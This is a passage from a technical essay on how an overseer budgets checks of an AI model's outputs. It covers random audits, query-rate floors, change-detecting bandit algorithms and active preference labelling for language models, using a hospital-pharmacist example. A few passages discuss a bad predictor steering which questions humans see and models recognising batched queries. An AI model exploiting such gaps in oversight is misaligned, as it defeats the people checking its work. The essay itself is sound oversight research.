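They compared their method with random sampling on survey, census and protein data. It needed between 70% and just over 85% fewer labels than random sampling without predictions to reach the same precision. It needed about 20–25% fewer than random sampling with predictions on the survey and protein data, and over 60% fewer on the census data. Much of the saving therefore came from the predictions rather than from choosing which data to label. In a survey test with a predictor trained on only ten examples, choosing by uncertainty did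 worse than random sampling. When the predictor was updated after every 100 responses, the method needed 30–35% fewer labels than random sampling.

An equal mixture doesn't always beat random sampling. In the example above, it would do slightly worse if there were 100 hidden errors instead of 50. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, therefore estimate the best mixture from early labels, while allowing for errors in that estimate. They prove that with many cases and good enough estimates of the prediction errors, the result is at least as precise as either rule alone. They tested the method on texts that GPT-4o had labelled for political bias, politeness and misinformation. The model's stated confidence was often too high, which gave some cases very small selection probabilities and made ordinary uncertainty sampling unreliable. The robust method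 was essentially never worse than uncertainty sampling or random sampling.

Which cases are best to label also depends on what the overseer wants to measure. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn a curve that sets each case's chance of being labeled according to its uncertainty, and they fit the curve to the question being studied. They used chest X-rays to estimate how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between patients above and below 40. Their labels were as informative as nearly three times as many random labels used without predictions. A hospital could use the same method to choose which cases to grade when comparing errors about children with errors about adults.

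More elaborate selection can also make the estimate worse. In *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the program picks each new case from all those not yet labelled, instead of accepting or skipping cases in a fixed order. The hospital could do this at the end of a day, when all the answers are available. Every remaining case's probability of being picked stays above a set minimum. The method was more efficient than the fixed-order version in the vast majority of tests on eight datasets, but comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform sampling, showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes made the estimate less precise.

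### How rare a failure random checks can find

If the pharmacist grades 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 1% is the upper limit with 95% confidence. In general, n clean checks give a limit of about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks. The calculation applies only if the program drew the answers at random, the model did not change in the meantime, and the pharmacist recognises every failure.

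Suppose a model fails in one episode out of 10,000. A million episodes contain about 100 failures, and labelling a random 1% of the episodes finds one failure on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the overseer needs to label about 3%, or 30,000 episodes. At 15 minutes each, that is 7,500 hours of the pharmacist's time, and most of the failures would still go unnoticed.

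Targeted queries can find far more. If a warning sign appears in 10,000 of the million episodes and accompanies 80 of the 100 failures, labelling those 10,000 finds all 80 but provides no information about the other 990,000 episodes. The overseer could instead label 5,000 episodes with the sign and 5,000 without it, each chosen at random. This would find about 40 failures and probably none of the remaining 20. But if the 5,000 episodes without the sign contained no failures, the overseer could bound the failure rate among all such episodes at about 0.06%, or roughly 600 failures. A random sample of this size can rule out common failures that occur without the sign, but not rare ones.

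*Handling adversarial errors* shows how random checks can miss a decisive mistake. In its example, an AI system says whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. The overseer asks the same question about each half of the range, checks that the answers are consistent, picks one half at random and repeats until a single number is left to check by hand. If the system is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its original answer is wrong, but the overseer reaches the number 1 only about once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano concludes that the overseer needs a way to focus on the cases most likely to be surprising.

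The overseer can also search for inputs that cause failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that this can require a prohibitive amount of computation when catastrophic behaviour is extremely rare. People using the system may try inputs that the search didn't cover.

### Asking people where predictors disagree

One way to choose surprising cases is to look for disagreement between predictors. *Active learning for opaque predictors* considers a bad hypothesis that matches the intended one except in a few strategically chosen situations. Feedback on any of those situations rules out the bad hypothesis, so the aim is to get that feedback quickly.

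Christiano's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* estimates how much this could save. In its example, a system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say, and a person has time to answer one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. The predictor can lose at most ten bits of accuracy in total relative to a good enough predictor before it learns to do as well.

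If the overseer picks the question at random, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the unacceptable prediction on a bad day with only one. Each such discovery may use up only one of the ten bits, so there could be 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days. Suppose instead that the system keeps an explicit list of hypotheses, of which at least one in 1,000 is good enough. If the overseer asks the question on which the hypotheses disagree most, there are at most 1,000 bad days. In a simple version with 1,000 hypotheses that each give a definite answer, every such question eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis, so 999 questions are enough.

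A neural network has no such list. It may be uncertain because it has learned too little, or because nobody could predict the person's answer. Feedback is useful when a better predictor would have predicted the answer well, but there is no clear way to tell this from the network's own predictions. Christiano therefore left the problem open for general predictors. In 2017 experiments on robots and games by Christiano and colleagues, choosing clips by reward-model disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

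Choosing questions by disagreement also gives a bad predictor some influence over what people are asked. It could deliberately disagree about a strange question that is harmful to put to a person. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* proposes using only questions that arise naturally, so that a bad predictor cannot invent one, though it can still wait for a suitable one. For each question in turn, the system compares the predictors that have scored well so far. If they agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks a person, gives the person's answer and updates the predictors' scores.

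For the hospital, this would have a further advantage over random checks afterwards, because the ward would receive the pharmacist's answer to a disputed question instead of the model's. But the ward would have to wait for it, perhaps in an emergency. The proposal suggests predicting future questions and settling some disagreements in advance, using a search too weak to find questions that a bad predictor has prepared. Ideally, the number of queries would grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of predictors, but the proposal includes no proof that it would.

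The scheme also assumes that at least one predictor is good. If all the predictors had learned the same outdated dose, only a random check could send that answer to the pharmacist.

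## How high to set the minimum query rate

An overseer who relies on random checks has to decide how often to make them. If the minimum rate is high, the pharmacist spends most of her time confirming good answers, but if it is low, a change in drug guidance can go unnoticed for thousands of rounds.

### A formula for the floor

Let ε be the floor, meaning the chance that the program sends any given answer to the pharmacist. Over T rounds, the floor costs cεT on average. Suppose the reward changes once, the model then loses g per round until somebody notices, and noticing takes m grades. Those grades take m/ε rounds to arrive on average, so the model loses gm/ε in the meantime. The total is

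cεT + gm/ε

The first term rises with ε and the second falls. Setting the derivative, cT − gm/ε², to zero gives

ε = √(gm/(cT))

At this rate the two terms are equal, and together they come to 2√(gmcT).

In the earlier example, new guidance at round 3,000 of 10,000 makes the model's usual reply 0.3 worse than the alternative. If c = 1 and detecting the change takes 50 grades, the best floor is √(15/10,000), or about 3.9%. At that floor, the model loses 387 to queries over the 10,000 rounds and another 387 during the roughly 1,290 rounds before the change is detected. The total is about 775, compared with the 2,100 the model would lose if it never queried again.

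The overseer does not need precise estimates. A floor of 2% gives a total of 950, and a floor of 8% gives 988. Using twice or half the best rate raises the total by only 25%. The best rate depends on the square root of gm, so misjudging gm by a factor of four changes the rate by only a factor of two.

### How the answer moves

The table changes one quantity at a time by a factor of four.

| Change to the example | Best floor | Rounds before anyone notices | Total |
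|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 1,290 | 775 |
| A query costs 4 | 1.9% | 2,580 | 1,549 |
| The run has 40,000 rounds, still with one change | 1.9% | 2,580 | 1,549 |
| Four changes, well apart | 7.7% | 645 | 1,549 |
| Noticing takes 200 grades | 7.7% | 2,580 | 1,549 |
| The loss is 0.075 per round | 1.9% | 2,580 | 387 |

At the hospital's original price of 0.2 per grading, the best floor is 8.7% and the total is 346.

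The third row is a poor basis for setting the floor in a run with no fixed end. If changes keep coming at an average rate of λ per round, a run of T rounds has λT changes on average, and the best floor is √(λgm/c), which doesn't depend on the length of the run. An overseer should therefore estimate how often guidance changes per thousand answers rather than the total number of changes.

The last row is unrealistic because small changes are harder to detect. With noisy grades, m grows roughly as 1/g². If a loss of 0.3 takes 50 grades to detect, a loss of 0.1 takes 450, and the formula gives a floor of 6.7% and a total of 1,342. But a loss of 0.1 ignored for the remaining 7,000 rounds adds up to only 700. In this example, a single change justifies a floor only if it reduces reward by more than about 0.15 per round. The overseer should set the rate for the smallest change worth catching and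 accept that smaller ones will go unnoticed.

A change may affect only some questions. If the new guidance concerns children, who account for one question in ten, relevant grades arrive at a tenth of the rate. With a 3.9% floor, detecting the change would take 12,900 rounds, longer than the run. The average loss also falls to a tenth, so the model loses about 210 over the remaining 7,000 rounds. The overseer can set a separate floor for children's questions by applying the formula to those 1,000 questions alone. At c = 1, the floor is 12% and the total is 245, more than the 210 it would prevent. At c = 0.2, the floor is 27% and the total is 110, so the separate floor is worthwhile.

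### What the floor costs if nothing changes

If the guidance stays the same, the 387 gradings bring no improvement and take the pharmacist about 97 hours, at a quarter of an hour each. An overseer who thinks a change has only probability p should multiply gm by p in the formula. For a 50% chance of the change at round 3,000, the best floor is 2.7%. The expected total is then 548, about half the 1,050 the model would lose on average without a floor. For a 10% chance, the best floor is 1.2% and the expected total is 245, slightly worse than the 210 without one. A floor lowers the expected total only if the probability of the change is above about 14%. At that probability, the best rate would take 3,500 rounds to reveal the change, half the rounds left after it happens.

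This calculation could justify dropping the floor, but it depends on p, and an overseer who stops querying also stops learning about p. The agent with the 0.01% estimate had the same problem. Past runs can help. If ten runs with a floor have passed without a change, the average is probably below 0.3 changes per run, by the same rule of three that applies to clean checks. Assuming 0.3 changes per run instead of one lowers the floor from 3.9% to 2.1%, and a hundred such runs would lower it to 0.7%. At such low query rates, however, a run can end before the pharmacist has seen enough grades to notice a change, so a run with no detected change is weaker evidence that nothing changed.

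### An early burst and then a constant rate

A learner with a minimum query rate still needs the early queries. In Paul Christiano's 2016 post on ALBA, a proposal for training AI systems in stages where each stage helps oversee the next, the learner asks for many rewards at the start and after that asks with probability ε.

If the learner uses Fixed-N for the early part, with K = 1 and c = 1, it would query all of the first 292 rounds and then a random 3.9% of the other 9,708, about 376 more. If the floor reveals a change, the learner needs another run of queries to find out which reply is now better. In the example, the pharmacist's grades reveal the change with about 5,700 rounds left, so Fixed-N would require about 200 queries. The formula leaves these out because their number is much the same whatever the floor. But a false alarm would lead to just as many queries, so the overseer should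 not restart the learner after two or three disappointing grades.

### HYQUE: spending a budget at an even pace

Sometimes the overseer has a budget instead of a price, such as 2,000 gradings for 10,000 answers. HYQUE, Li and Li's algorithm, decides when to spend the budget without knowing how much the rewards will change. It reserves about half for a baseline and releases the rest when spending falls behind an even pace.

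The baseline works as follows:

1. HYQUE divides the run into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. With this budget, the first four last 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds.
2. Within a block, it starts copies of the bandit algorithm UCB at random, with different lengths. In the 80-round block, one copy always covers the whole block. Copies of 40, 20 and 10 rounds start at each of their possible places with probabilities of 71%, 50% and 35%.
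3. Where copies overlap, the shortest one acts. Short copies can catch large changes quickly, while long ones collect enough grades to find small changes.
4. Each copy queries the first tenth of its active rounds. In the rest, it picks actions as often as it did while querying, so an action it chose in 20 of 50 queried rounds gets a 40% chance each time.

While running, HYQUE tests whether the rewards have changed. One test checks for rewards well above the maximum the copies had estimated, and the other for rewards well below their estimates. If either test detects a change, HYQUE starts again with the shortest block.

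The on-demand part adds queries when HYQUE has used fewer than an even pace would have, minus a buffer that prevents sudden bursts. At round 4,000, an even pace would have used 800 queries. If HYQUE has not restarted, the buffer is 224, so the on-demand part adds a query to a round that would otherwise have none if HYQUE has used fewer than 576. The baseline alone would have used about 400 by then.

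Li and Li state that, with K actions, a budget of B and a total change in rewards of V, HYQUE's regret per round is at most of order (KV/B)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate under drift. This result holds if B grows faster than T^(3/4) and V lies between 1/K and √B/K. They report no experiments.

HYQUE can leave long gaps between queries because each copy makes its queries in a batch. Li and Li show that the chance of the baseline going more than T/√B rounds (here 224) without a query is at most exp(−C·B^(3/4)/√T) for some constant C. If C is 1, this bound is about 5%. With a random floor at the baseline's average rate of 10%, the probability of such a gap would be below one in ten billion. Batches of queries are also easier for a model to recognise than queries drawn independently.

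The bound can help an overseer who has a price but no budget and expects gradual drift. Multiplying it by T, adding the query costs, cB, and minimising the sum gives

B = (T(KV)^(1/3)/(3c))^(3/4)

For two actions, V = 1, c = 1 and 10,000 rounds, B is about 520, or 5.2% of rounds. The formula ignores constants and logarithms, so it is more reliable for relative changes in the rate than for the rate itself. Doubling the drift V raises the best rate by only 19%, while doubling c lowers it by 41%. With sudden changes, doubling their number raises the best rate by 41%, and doubling c lowers it by 29%.

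### Whether HYQUE's guarantee still holds

HYQUE's copies of different lengths come from MASTER, a method Wei and Luo designed for learners that see every reward and presented in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021). MASTER can wrap many ordinary learning algorithms, and Wei and Luo set out to prove that it achieves the best possible regret without prior information about how often or how much rewards change.

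*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) reports an error in that proof. At the start of each block, MASTER randomly draws which copies will start and when. A central lemma counts how many draws it takes before a copy of the right length starts and can detect a change. The lemma treats the draws as independent, each with its original probability, while also assuming that the block is still running. But a block ends early if a copy detects a change, so its end depends on the draws. Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that this assumption changes the probabilities and makes the draws dependent. Removing it does not help, because once a block has ended, the next one follows a different timetable. They doubt there is an easy fix and think the bound may need a completely different proof.

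A repair may still be possible. Whether a block has survived to a given round depends only on earlier draws, so a proof that conditions only on those draws might keep the original probabilities. Checking this would require working through the whole lemma.

To bound HYQUE's regret in queried rounds, Li and Li argue that it behaves like MASTER in those rounds and reuse MASTER's analysis. They then multiply the result by about 2T/B to cover errors in the unqueried rounds. If MASTER's proof fails, so does the proof of HYQUE's upper bound. The bound could still be true, so whether HYQUE achieves the best rate is unsettled. A flaw in MASTER's proof would not affect the lower bound or their argument that HYQUE stays within its budget.

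MASTER also has a practical problem that a corrected proof would not solve. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, 2024) proves that MASTER's change tests do not trigger in runs of practical length, so it performs much like an algorithm that restarts at random. In simulated bandits, methods with a dedicated change detector consistently did better than MASTER. For tasks with several steps and few situations, Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before its tests could trigger.

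HYQUE's tests have similar thresholds. One fails if a copy's estimates exceed its observed rewards by at least

18(log T + 1) × log(T/δ) × (√(K log n/n) + K/n)

on average, where n is the number of queries the copy has made and δ is the allowed probability of error. For two actions, 10,000 rounds, 1,000 queries and δ = 0.05, this threshold is about 270. Rewards and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can never exceed 1. The threshold falls below 1 only after several billion queries. At the hospital, HYQUE would therefore never detect a change. It would still adapt somewhat, because new copies keep starting with no memory of old grades.

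An overseer who can estimate V can more safely use Rexp3B, a simpler algorithm by Li and Li whose proof does not rely on MASTER. It divides the run into equal batches, queries at the start of each one, and then picks actions at random from those it chose while querying. With two actions, V = 1 and 2,000 queries in 10,000 rounds, each batch lasts 885 rounds and begins with about 177 queries. The algorithm discards what it learned at the end of each batch, so it does not need to detect changes. Its weakness is the gap between sets of queries, which is about 700 rounds in this example.

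### Adding a change detector

Detection Augmented Learning, the method of Gerogiannis and colleagues, separates the jobs that MASTER and HYQUE combine. An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses most actions, but a forced exploration schedule occasionally overrides it and plays each action from a short list of probes. A change detector examines the rewards, and if it finds a change, the method restarts both the bandit algorithm and the detector from scratch.

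The designer picks the probes so that any change worth detecting alters the average reward of at least one of them. If an action's reward is a weighted sum of ten numerical features, ten suitably chosen actions are enough, even if a hundred are available.

One of the detectors, the generalised likelihood ratio test, splits a probe's n rewards into earlier and later ones at every possible point. For a split after the first k rewards, it calculates

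k × D(earlier average, overall average) + (n − k) × D(later average, overall average)

where D is the KL divergence between reward distributions with those two averages. The result is large if two separate averages fit the rewards much better than one. In their experiments, Gerogiannis and colleagues signal a change when it reaches log(n^(3/2)/δ), with δ = 1/√T.

This test can supply the m in the formula for the floor. Suppose the pharmacist has already graded a reply 300 times in a 10,000-round run, and its average grade then falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If she marks it only right or wrong, the test typically needs about 80 new grades, and the best floor is 4.9%. If she gives finer grades with a standard deviation of 0.2, the test needs about 12, and the best floor is 1.9%. More informative grading can reduce the number of checks by more than half if each check takes no longer.

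For bandits where every round presents the same choice, the share of rounds spent on forced exploration is

α = √(kN/T) / (2(log T)²)

where N is the number of probes and k is one more than the number of restarts so far. The floor formula also grows with the square root of the number of changes divided by T. Here the method does not need that number in advance, since it counts its own restarts and probes more often after each one.

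Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that the method keeps the ordinary algorithm's regret rate within each stable period and that the probes add regret of order √(N × (changes + 1) × T), ignoring logarithms. The proof assumes that changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the detector to collect rewards before and after each one.

Detection Augmented Learning consistently did better than competing methods on eleven simulated benchmarks of 50,000 rounds, in which rewards changed suddenly about 9, 76 or 660 times or drifted gradually. On nine real datasets, including click logs, clinical trials and sensor readings, it came first or close to first. Its lead was largest when rewards stayed stable for long periods. In another test, rewards drifted at random and a competitor, WeightUCB, was given the total amount of drift. Detection Augmented Learning did better when the drift was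 slow, with less than a seventh of WeightUCB's regret in one case. When the drift was fast, WeightUCB did better in two of the three settings.

These results are less applicable to a setting where observing each reward costs money. With ten probes and 50,000 rounds, the formula for α gives one set of probes about every 166,000 rounds, which is longer than the run. In the tests with a limited set of actions, the detector also used the rewards the learner saw in ordinary play, and these probably accounted for most of its detections. Those rewards were free in the tests, but the hospital would have to pay for each one. An overseer who used this formula to set the minimum query rate would make almost no queries after the start.

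### Choosing what to probe

Another experiment is closer to the hospital's problem because its detectors used only the probes. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared a fixed rotation through the probes with a rule that favours those showing the most evidence of a change. Each probe's score is its test result divided by its number of observations, plus a bonus if that evidence has been variable and the rule has tried the probe only a few times recently. This is an acquisition rule with a floor, because it still plays every probe once per block and chooses which probes to play only in the last third of each block.

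| Rounds | Regret, fixed rotation | Regret, chosen probes | Changes detected, fixed rotation | Changes detected, chosen probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,055 | 3,083 | 5.1 of 9.3 | 6.3 of 9.3 |
| 200,000 | 8,176 | 7,775 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| 500,000 | 13,975 | 12,251 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,989 | 18,320 | 13.1 of 15.7 | 13.9 of 15.7 |

Choosing the probes instead of using a fixed rotation reduced regret by 5% to 13% at the three longer run lengths and made no real difference to regret at the shortest. The average delay before a detection fell from 1,624 rounds to 1,030 in the shortest runs and from 7,482 to 3,288 in the longest. These results come from one type of bandit, with 10 or 15 runs for each length. With a fixed rotation, the method missed almost half the changes in the shortest runs, so the overseer cannot assume that nothing has changed when the detector reports no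 change.

Unlike a query floor, forced exploration lowers the reward the learner earns. A floor checks only the answers the model already gives, so it can reveal that the usual reply has become worse but not that a rejected one has become better. To detect that improvement in a bandit, the learner has to play the rejected action and accept its lower reward. If it is also charged c for the grade, each probe reduces its net reward by c plus the difference in reward between the two actions. At the hospital, the program can avoid losing that difference by having the model write the rejected reply for the pharmacist alone, while the ward receives the usual one.

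## Language-model training: chosen labels against random labels

A random floor uses gradings that could have gone to answers an acquisition rule predicts will be more informative. The overseer's loss depends on how much more the model learns from a chosen label than from a random one. In studies of language models, some rules cut the number of labels needed by a third or more, some make no difference, and some do worse than random selection.

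### How a rule scores a pair of answers

Most of these studies use comparisons of two answers instead of grades. Suppose the pharmacist has time to compare only one of two remaining pairs. The answers in pair A give the same advice in different words, while those in pair B recommend different doses. The program has trained two reward models from different starting points. For pair A, both predict a 50% chance that she will prefer the first answer. For pair B, one predicts 90% and the other 30%, an average of 60%.

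The simplest rule picks the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. A common measure of this uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the prediction is certain. Pair A scores 1.00 and pair B scores 0.97, so the pharmacist has to choose between two wordings of the same advice.

A disagreement rule compares the reward models' predictions with each other. Their standard deviation is 0 for pair A and 0.30 for pair B, so this rule picks pair B. Expected information gain also measures disagreement, but in bits:

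gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the correct reward model were known. For pair A the gain is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0. For pair B it is 0.97 − (0.47 + 0.88)/2, or about 0.30. The pharmacist's choice between the two doses would help show which reward model is better.

A diversity rule adds a bonus for questions unlike those already labelled. Suppose pair A concerns a new drug and gets a bonus of 0.40, while pair B concerns a common antibiotic and gets 0.05. The totals are then 0.40 for pair A and 0.35 for pair B, so the pharmacist gets pair A instead of pair B. Which pair is chosen therefore depends on how heavily the designer weights the bonus.

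Other rules come from the statistics of experimental design. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes rules that pick the pairs expected to give the most precise estimates of the reward model's parameters. These rules often use a simplified approximation of the reward model near its current estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adds that existing guarantees mostly concern the worst case and do not adapt to the difficulty of the specific problem.

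### The first studies

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early attempt by Gleave and Irving to choose comparisons by expected information gain did no better than random selection. Melo and colleagues attribute this to poor uncertainty estimates and large batches. If a program chooses a large batch by scoring every pair before it sees any new labels, the top 50 pairs may all concern the same antibiotic, for example, and one label would make most of the others unnecessary.

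Their own rule adds a diversity bonus to the information gain and recalculates the bonus after each pick within a batch. They tested it on preferences people had already recorded. It needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection on a dataset of Reddit posts and 68% fewer on a dataset of news articles. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, also reported that choosing queries by uncertainty greatly reduced the number needed. They updated only the reward model, so the language model's answers did not change as the labels came in.

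Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, did train the language model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr. Their program requests a label only if the model's implied rewards for the two answers are close. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own guess of the label. The table gives average scores on six public benchmarks.

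| Training | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped partway | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Chosen pairs only | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| Chosen pairs plus the model's guesses | 32,000 | 59.01 |

The method in the last row used half as many labels, but the fourth row shows that its gain did not come from choosing the pairs. Without the model's guesses on the remaining pairs, training on the chosen labels gave slightly worse results than training on a similar number of unselected ones. Compared with ordinary DPO on all pairs, the model in the last row did better on a test of truthfulness but worse on mathematics and general knowledge.

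### Choosing which answers to compare

Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving relative to offline training. Their online method without the uncertainty rule is a fairer baseline. With or without the rule, the current policy writes 16 answers to each question. The baseline sends two chosen at random to a simulated labeller. The full method adds an ensemble of 100 small networks and sends the pair on which the networks' predicted probabilities vary most.

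In one of their examples, the task is to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The rule rated "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair to compare, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative. The full method achieved higher win rates than the random-pair baseline, but they show the difference only in a graph and do not convert it into a number of labels.

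Their rule chooses only which answers to compare. Every question in a randomly ordered set of 200,000 gets one comparison, so if 5% of the questions concern children, about 5% of the labels do too, however confident the reward model is. This resembles a random floor for questions, but not for answers.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods of picking two answers to each question. Thirty open-weight language models supplied the answers, and a large language model judged them. The researchers used each set of labels to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model for five of the nine methods.

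| How the program picks the two answers | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are each likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One from a small Qwen model and one from a large one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

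Differences below 0.008 for fine-tuned models and 0.02 for reward models count as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning and no better for the reward model. Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality worked much better. With 5,000 to 10,000 such labels, the fine-tuned model outperformed one trained on 60,000 random labels. The reward model needed about 40,000 to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection.

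The method in the last row used no labels and always treated the larger model's answer as better, yet it produced the best fine-tuned model. Much of the benefit in fine-tuning therefore seems to come from the contrast between the two answers rather than from the judge's labels. About two-thirds of the quality-gap rule's lead over random choice came from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two other training methods, random pairs did remarkably well, but only in large numbers.

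### Where random choice did as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that choosing which pairs of answers to label had no consistent advantage over picking them at random, in tests on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Christiano and colleagues also found no consistent advantage in their experiments on robots and games. Oh, Lee and colleagues' rule first picks the questions on which the model's answers are least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward. They ran online DPO with pairs chosen by this rule and with random pairs, using the same number of labels for both.

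On a harmlessness test with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs gave higher win rates against the starting model than chosen pairs did for all three language models tested. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 85% with random pairs and 66% with chosen ones. With a strong open reward model as the judge, random and chosen pairs performed similarly. The rule for choosing pairs also increased the time for each cycle of querying and updating from 9 seconds to 181. If the chosen labels were better, that extra time would matter little to a hospital that pays for 15 minutes of the pharmacist's time per label.

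Chosen pairs did help in some unstable runs. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs with a safety-focused judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points, though the three runs differed widely. With chosen pairs, accuracy barely changed. Oh and colleagues suggest that the rule for choosing pairs may prevent occasional collapses without making labels more efficient. They tested only one rule, and their results may not carry over to much larger models.

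### Correct answers for a fifth of the questions

Some training needs a reference answer instead of a preference. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics questions, 20% of which came with correct answers. For the rest, most methods treated the model's most common answer as correct. The table gives average accuracy on six other mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

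| Questions with correct answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| A random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| The 20% with the most varied answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| The 20% where a correction matters most | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% chosen by CARE, their method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) argues that random annotation wastes labels in this kind of training and that labels should go to the most uncertain questions. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, choosing questions by a simple uncertainty rule worked about as well as choosing them at random, and neither clearly improved on training without any correct answers. The model kept learning from its own wrong majority answers on the 80% of questions left unlabeled, and most runs eventually collapsed.

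The fourth row measures how much a correction would change the training signal. The training method gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose five of eight answers are 10 mg and three are 5 mg, and the correct answer is 5 mg. If the program accepts the majority answer, the advantages are 0.77 for 10 mg and −1.29 for 5 mg. The correct label reverses both signs, so the distance between the two lists of eight advantages is √32, about 5.7, the largest possible with eight answers. But if all eight answers are 10 mg, they all get the same reward with or without the correction, so all the advantages and the score are 0.

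A rule based on this score never requests a label for a unanimous mistake because the label would not change the training update, but the hospital would still want to know about the mistake.

Computing the score requires the correct answer, so the fourth row is a benchmark and not a usable rule. CARE estimates the score with two small classifiers. It accepts the majority answer where that looks reliable, requests labels for the doubtful questions with the highest estimated scores, and drops the other doubtful ones. For the 8B model, choosing labels by the true scores gave accuracy 4.1 percentage points higher than choosing at random. CARE gained another 4.1 points even though it only estimates the scores, so its treatment of unlabelled questions probably mattered about as much as its choice of labels. Replacing its final choice with a random one lowered accuracy, so the choice helped too.

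### Why the results differ

Even a well-chosen pair can provide little information, because human labels are noisy. Melo and colleagues note that labellers typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time in such datasets. Suppose two reward models make opposite predictions about a pair. If the labeller is always right, one label shows which model is correct and provides 1 bit of information, but if the labeller picks the better answer only 70% of the time, the label provides 0.12 bits.

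This problem doesn't show up in experiments where simulated labellers follow one consistent reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection on simulated control tasks. In the main experiments, which used a perfectly consistent labeller, the benefit of active selection varied from task to task. When a crowd of people supplied the labels, no method did better with active selection than with random. The crowd may have held conflicting preferences that a single reward model could not represent. Melo and colleagues used human labels, so their savings are stronger evidence in this respect.

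Many rules also measure uncertainty badly. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, splits a judge's uncertainty into a reducible part, which shrinks with more labels, and an irreducible part, which comes from real disagreement among experts. The judge's stated confidence did not predict its error. On a dataset of real human disagreement, ranking cases by the estimated reducible part removed 83% more error than ranking them by total uncertainty, for the same number of expert labels. But picking the cases with the fewest labels so far worked just as well and needs no uncertainty estimate.

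Random selection is harder to beat when the questions are already varied. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own answers vary enough for random pairs to teach it what it needs. Choosing helps more when most cases are routine, as in a hospital where nine questions in ten concern the same few drugs. The best selection method also depends on how the labels will be used. In Melikidze and colleagues' tests, pairs with a clear contrast helped most with fine-tuning, while random pairs did well for reward models, perhaps because reward models need a wider range of examples.

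### Automatic graders and scarce experts

An overseer can have a cheap automatic grader label most cases and send the rest to an expert. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a fast reward model for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to a stronger language model. This worked better than choosing which comparisons to send at random, for the same number of calls to the stronger model. The paper suggests sending the most uncertain cases to people but does not test this.

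Suppose an automatic judge grades 1,000 of the hospital model's answers and gets 100 of them wrong. It has low confidence in 200 of its grades, which include 60 of the errors, and the pharmacist can check 100 grades. If she checks only low-confidence grades, she finds 30 errors on average. If she checks grades at random, she finds ten. If she checks 80 low-confidence grades and 20 drawn at random from the whole set, she finds about 26. That is about four fewer than if she checks only low-confidence grades, but the random checks give the hospital some chance of noticing the 40 errors that the judge made with confidence.

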